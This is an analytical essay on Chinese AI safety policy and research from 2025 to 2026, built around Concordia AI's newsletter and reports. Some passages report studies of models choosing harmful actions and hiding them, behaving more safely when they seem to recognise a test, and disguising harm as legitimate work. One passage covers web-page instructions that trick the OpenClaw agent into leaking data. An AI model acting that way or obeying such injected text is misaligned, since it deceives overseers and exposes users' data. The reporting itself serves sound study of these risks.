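China's plans for AI legislation became less ambitious in 2025. The cabinet's yearly plans for 2023 and 2024 had listed a draft AI law as being prepared for the legislature. In March 2025, the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, and Concordia AI wrote in issue 19 of its newsletter that a general AI law appeared distant. The cabinet's 2025 plan, released in May, replaced the reference to a draft law with one to legislative work for AI's "healthy development".

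Outside experts kept drafting legislation anyway, and in March the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group released a third version of its model law. It added protection for whistleblowers who report serious harms or falsified safety assessments. Concordia AI thought the new version added little else on safety and stressed again that it was not a government draft.

By issue 21, Concordia AI interpreted the delay more positively. It relied on two newspaper essays by Zhang Linghan, who led the other expert draft. Zhang argued that the government's approach was evolving and had not stalled. On this view, the government would first add AI provisions to other laws, such as the road traffic law, and pass small, targeted regulations, leaving a comprehensive law for later. Concordia AI concluded that the law "remains on the table" without being urgent. Zhang knows the process well, but has spent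 years promoting such a law and so has a reason to deny that it has failed. The plans themselves fit either account. They do show that the licensing of risky AI that Concordia AI had considered possible in 2023 was no closer by mid-2025.

### More papers, and what they tested

Tse's op-ed also states that the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety had more than doubled "over the past year". Tse may have meant the rise from 2023 to 2024, which was already more than a doubling in Concordia AI's review of 2024. If Tse meant the year to mid-2025, output had started rising fast again after a year in which Concordia AI thought it might have levelled off. The republished paragraphs include no figures that would settle which period Tse meant. The first reading seems safer because it doesn't require a new surge.

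The papers in the newsletter show Chinese researchers working on the risks that the national standards omit. A team with members from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute put 12 leading models through 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions on their own and then tried to hide them, and models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. Researchers at Fudan University found that more capable models were more likely to act more safely when they seemed to recognise a test. The safety test results that companies report, in China or elsewhere, may therefore make models look safer than they are.

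Other work examined weaknesses in existing safeguards. Researchers from China and Singapore found that attacks on safeguards were about 37% more likely to succeed against models that reason about images and text than against the simpler models they were built from. A team from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University studied unlearning, which other Chinese groups had taken up by May 2024. They found that many methods only suppress harmful knowledge, which returns after a little retraining.

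By this time, Chinese scientists were also using Concordia AI's counts to present their field abroad. At the French summit in February 2025, the computer scientist Andrew Yao cited the State of AI Safety in China series when describing the growth of safety research in Chinese institutions. Yao was speaking at the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, state-backed labs and government think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

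### Events after the cut-off

CnAISDA claimed government backing at its launch, but no official had publicly confirmed it, so issue 19 left the question open. At WAIC in July, an official from China's main economic planning agency said that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". CnAISDA also ran the conference's first plenary session on safety, where Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu's warning is stronger evidence of official interest than most expert statements, because CAICT tests models and helps write standards.

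Safety had moved to a more prominent stage at the conference but took up little more of the programme. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance, compared with 15 the year before, and called the level roughly consistent.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the conference's opening ceremony, tentatively to be based in Shanghai. An action plan released at the conference supported UN-centred governance, shared safety testing and exchanges of information about threats. Concordia AI had reported since 2023 that China wanted new AI institutions under the UN, and a body based in Shanghai might not fit that. Concordia AI thought there were too few details to judge the organisation's impact, and did not discuss how it would relate to the UN.

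Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, another of the conference's main safety announcements. It sets red lines and earlier warning signs for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. A companion report, to which Concordia AI's technical staff contributed, gives the results of testing 18 leading models against these limits. The framework has the kind of thresholds that the company commitments lack, but publishing it doesn't oblige DeepSeek or Alibaba to use it.

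Concordia AI disclosed its role in the special edition, and that role matters to readers looking for outside confirmation. Elmgren, Singer and Guest cite the laboratory's framework and test results in assessing whether China is serious about safety. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists both the framework and the 2025 report among its references. Concordia AI helped write both documents, though a reader could easily take them as separate pieces of evidence about China.

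## The 2026 report, its website and the briefs that followed

Concordia AI released the fourth edition of *State of AI Safety in China* on 14 July 2026, along with a companion website, aisafetychina.com. Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse wrote the report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, continuing from the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition had received one sentence in the newsletter. Wagner and Lindblad, who write most of the newsletter's regular issues, announced the 2026 edition in a separate post.

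### The paper counts

Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who attended WAIC in July 2026, gave a similar figure from the report's website of 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026.

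Early in 2025, Concordia AI had suggested that interest might have levelled off at about 18 papers a month, but any pause was short. Comparing two single months could mislead, since researchers often post papers around conference deadlines, but the size of Concordia AI's papers database also suggests growth. Its spring 2026 newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports over 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025. The earlier monthly averages imply roughly 270 by mid-December 2024. Unless Concordia AI also added many older papers, output in 2025 was therefore about 37 a month, twice the 2024 rate, and it rose by another half by April 2026. This makes Tse's claim in *Time* that output had more than doubled "over the past year" plausible, even if it referred to the year to mid-2025.

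Labenz says the number of papers has risen more than tenfold since 2023, from a couple a month. Concordia AI's average for 2023 was about 7 a month, which makes the rise about eightfold.

Neither Labenz nor EconoTimes mentions whether Concordia AI kept its 2024 requirement that a paper study a frontier model. That requirement once excluded a lot of safety research, but even unchanged it would probably let in more papers now. In 2024, Concordia AI counted GPT-3.5 as a frontier model, and most new research on language models uses something at least that capable.

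EconoTimes reports that the 2026 edition counts 28 key research groups, including 20 at universities, and that Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. Concordia AI had listed 24 groups in December 2024. The monthly figures suggest that the database had since grown to about 1,000 papers. If a group still needed only three papers from the whole database to be listed, the total should have risen by far more than four. Concordia AI may have raised the threshold or counted only recent papers, so the small increase doesn't show that the field gained few new groups.

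The large share of universities fits what Labenz saw. China has no equivalent of the nonprofits that do much of the safety research in the United States, and professors do similar work instead. EconoTimes quotes the writer Nick Corvino as saying that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". One possible exception is an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University. Labenz attended its launch in July, where people said the money came from neither the government nor the university. Labenz guessed that it was philanthropic.

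### What readers can check on the website

Aisafetychina.com lets readers search the database's papers and research groups and see how Concordia AI classifies them. Readers can check the monthly totals by looking at the papers counted and judging whether each is about frontier safety. Papers that Concordia AI missed are harder to spot, because readers have to find them elsewhere.

In the Cognitive Revolution episode, Labenz matches a selection of Chinese papers with Western research on deception, self-replication and models that recognise tests. One of the Chinese papers, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, concerns models that comply on the surface while their internal representations remain unaligned, and the newsletter had listed it that spring. The titles and abstracts are good evidence that Chinese and Western researchers work on similar problems, but they can't show whether the work is equally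 good, and Labenz admits not having studied one of the papers in any depth.

Labenz also asked AI models how many safety papers the English-speaking world produces, and got estimates from 50 to a few hundred a month. Because there is no common rule for what counts as a safety paper, that range is consistent with anything from rough parity with China to a large Western lead.

### Five companies out of ten

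For the 2026 edition, Concordia AI reviewed the safety disclosures of ten major Chinese developers. Labenz reports that five had recently published a safety evaluation with a model release, though not necessarily with every release. Labenz's impression from conversations in China was that large established companies such as Alibaba, Ant Group and Tencent were more inclined to do safety work than the startups racing to catch up.

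A later count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis suggests much less disclosure. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch. The two findings are compatible because a company counts towards Concordia AI's five if it published one recent evaluation, while SemiAnalysis counts every release, including those from years when hardly anyone published such tests. Concordia AI's figure is better for seeing which companies have started to disclose results, and SemiAnalysis's is better for estimating the chance that a given model has public results. Neither covers tests that companies ran privately.

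Labenz also offers an explanation for why Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments never published the risk frameworks they had promised. On this view, companies and officials both regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. This is plausible in a system where, according to Labenz, companies deal with the CAC weekly and sometimes daily, but it doesn't explain why the companies signed the commitments.

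### Agents become a policy matter

The newsletter's biggest policy story in the edition's period was the spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent that can use software and websites on a user's behalf. It spread quickly in China in early 2026. On 5 February a vulnerability database under the industry ministry warned of security risks in some versions. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about malicious plugins and about instructions hidden in web pages that trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the topic passed a million views on the social network RedNote. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software safely, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* recounts.

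AIIA had already led commitments on agent safety, which 13 companies signed in early February. The July 2025 revision of its general commitments had dropped their reference to agents, so the new commitments brought the subject back in a separate text.

On 20 March, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its priorities for 2026 include agent safety and "guardrails", which may refer to TC260's proposed guide to guardrails against loss of control.

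TC260 next published a 90-page report on agents. It identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Concordia AI found that the report mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, with some measures for limiting an agent's autonomy and stepping in when it goes wrong. Concordia AI saw a shift from one-off warnings to a more systematic approach, which seems fair. Near the end of the same issue, it also disclosed that it had joined the new working group, so it is now helping to shape the standards it reports on.

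Chinese researchers were also finding problems other than leaks. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and stronger reasoning did not help. Researchers at Fudan University found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their actions as legitimate.

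The binding rules of that spring dealt with more immediate harms. In April the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions that bans virtual partners for minors. The draft had required a person to take over in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts. The final version replaced this with "necessary intervention measures" and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. Final rules on ethics reviews, also issued in April, dropped a phrase that would have let institutions go without a review committee if conditions did not permit one.

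China was still not close to a general AI law. Scholars at Nanjing University published a third expert draft, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group outlined a fourth version of its own draft, which would require developers to guard against catastrophic loss of control. At about the same time, two articles in state media argued that the country was not ready for a unified law.

### CAICT widens its tests

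CAICT published a research report on AI safety in November 2025, which Jeffrey Ding featured in translation in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report acknowledges that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. CAICT also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

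Three months later, CAICT added loss of control to its AI Safety Benchmark, along with deception, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI found this especially notable because the results CAICT published in 2025 had covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The two documents don't have to conflict, since an unlikely event is worth testing for if its consequences would be bad enough.

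So far, though, CAICT has tested only part of what it has announced. Its plans for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. The first results were for agents that run on users' devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. CAICT normally publishes results without naming the companies, so the public can't use the results to choose between models or to check a particular developer's promises.

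### After the edition's cut-off

The edition's account of Chinese leaders' views was out of date within days. On 17 July, Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time and gave the opening speech. He called for faster improvement in safeguards against loss of control, and for monitoring, early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. The April 2025 Politburo session had not specified which risks such systems should address. Labenz finds incomplete the cynical reading that "loss of control" means the party losing control of people. Xi's reference to human control supports Labenz's view, but a speech does not set requirements for companies.

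The newsletter covered the conference in a special edition on 28 July. By then it had changed a good deal from the unsigned digest of 2023. It now has separate sections for regular briefs, analysis, Concordia AI's own work and safety evaluations. The regular issues have named authors and headlines that lead with the main story. The four briefs of September and October came out about two weeks apart on average, close to the pace Concordia AI originally planned. Brief 31, from 29 October, was still the latest on 24 November.

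These briefs already update much of the edition. Brief 28 leads with the CAC flagging loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. Concordia AI had found no such risks in the CAC's 2023 rules, so the regulator's concerns had widened, though its requirements may not have. Brief 29 covers the third version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The second version came out in September 2025, and as of issue 26 TC260 had not updated its list of planned standards to match, so new tests may come long after a new framework.

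The same briefs cover talks between China and the United States. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that in late 2025 Xi told President Trump the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI. The newsletter covered the launch of an AI dialogue in May 2026. At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

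However, neither government agreed to slow down. Lee (2026) adds in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry had dismissed an American AI executive's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Xi's calls for human control are therefore weak evidence that China would accept limits on development.

Brief 31 covers China's 16 October proposal to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the proposal applies to models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but not to access through an API, where the model stays on the company's servers. The motive is mainly rivalry with the United States, but the proposal matters for safety because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and nobody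 can recall a model once people abroad have copies. Concordia AI stated in the brief's headline that the controls would not end such releases.

Company news also became more prominent. The four briefs cover a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking by agents, and limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. A count of published evaluations would include none of this, so the edition's figure of five out of ten is a narrow measure of what companies do.

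### Testing the models directly

The reports survey what others publish and disclose, but Concordia AI tests the models itself for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform gives 47 frontier models a capability score and a safety score, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control.

Labenz compares the results with Zhou Bowen's "45-degree line", the idea that safety should rise in step with capability. The models that companies offer only through their own services are mostly American and are on or above the line, while those that anyone can download are mostly Chinese and tend to fall below it. Adam Gleave of the American research group FAR.AI ranks developers in a similar order by how hard their safeguards are to get around, with OpenAI and Anthropic first. Concordia AI had reason to present Chinese AI safety favourably, so its unflattering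 results for Chinese models are more credible than flattering ones would have been.

The scores combine many tests, and Labenz had not worked out what a given score means for how a model behaves. Where possible, Concordia AI tests a model through its developer's API, which includes any filters the developer has added. Someone who downloads the model can run it without those filters, so the scores may understate the danger of downloadable models.

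The newsletter publishes the platform's results. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched a second version of the platform at WAIC on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. New tests might account for part of the increase.

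Concordia AI also tests models for pay. In November 2026 it published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which DeepSeek commissioned. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms guard against the most direct kinds of pressure, but a tester may still want to be hired again. Unlike the May 2024 edition, the disclosure names a client, so readers can take the payment into account when the newsletter or a later edition discusses DeepSeek.
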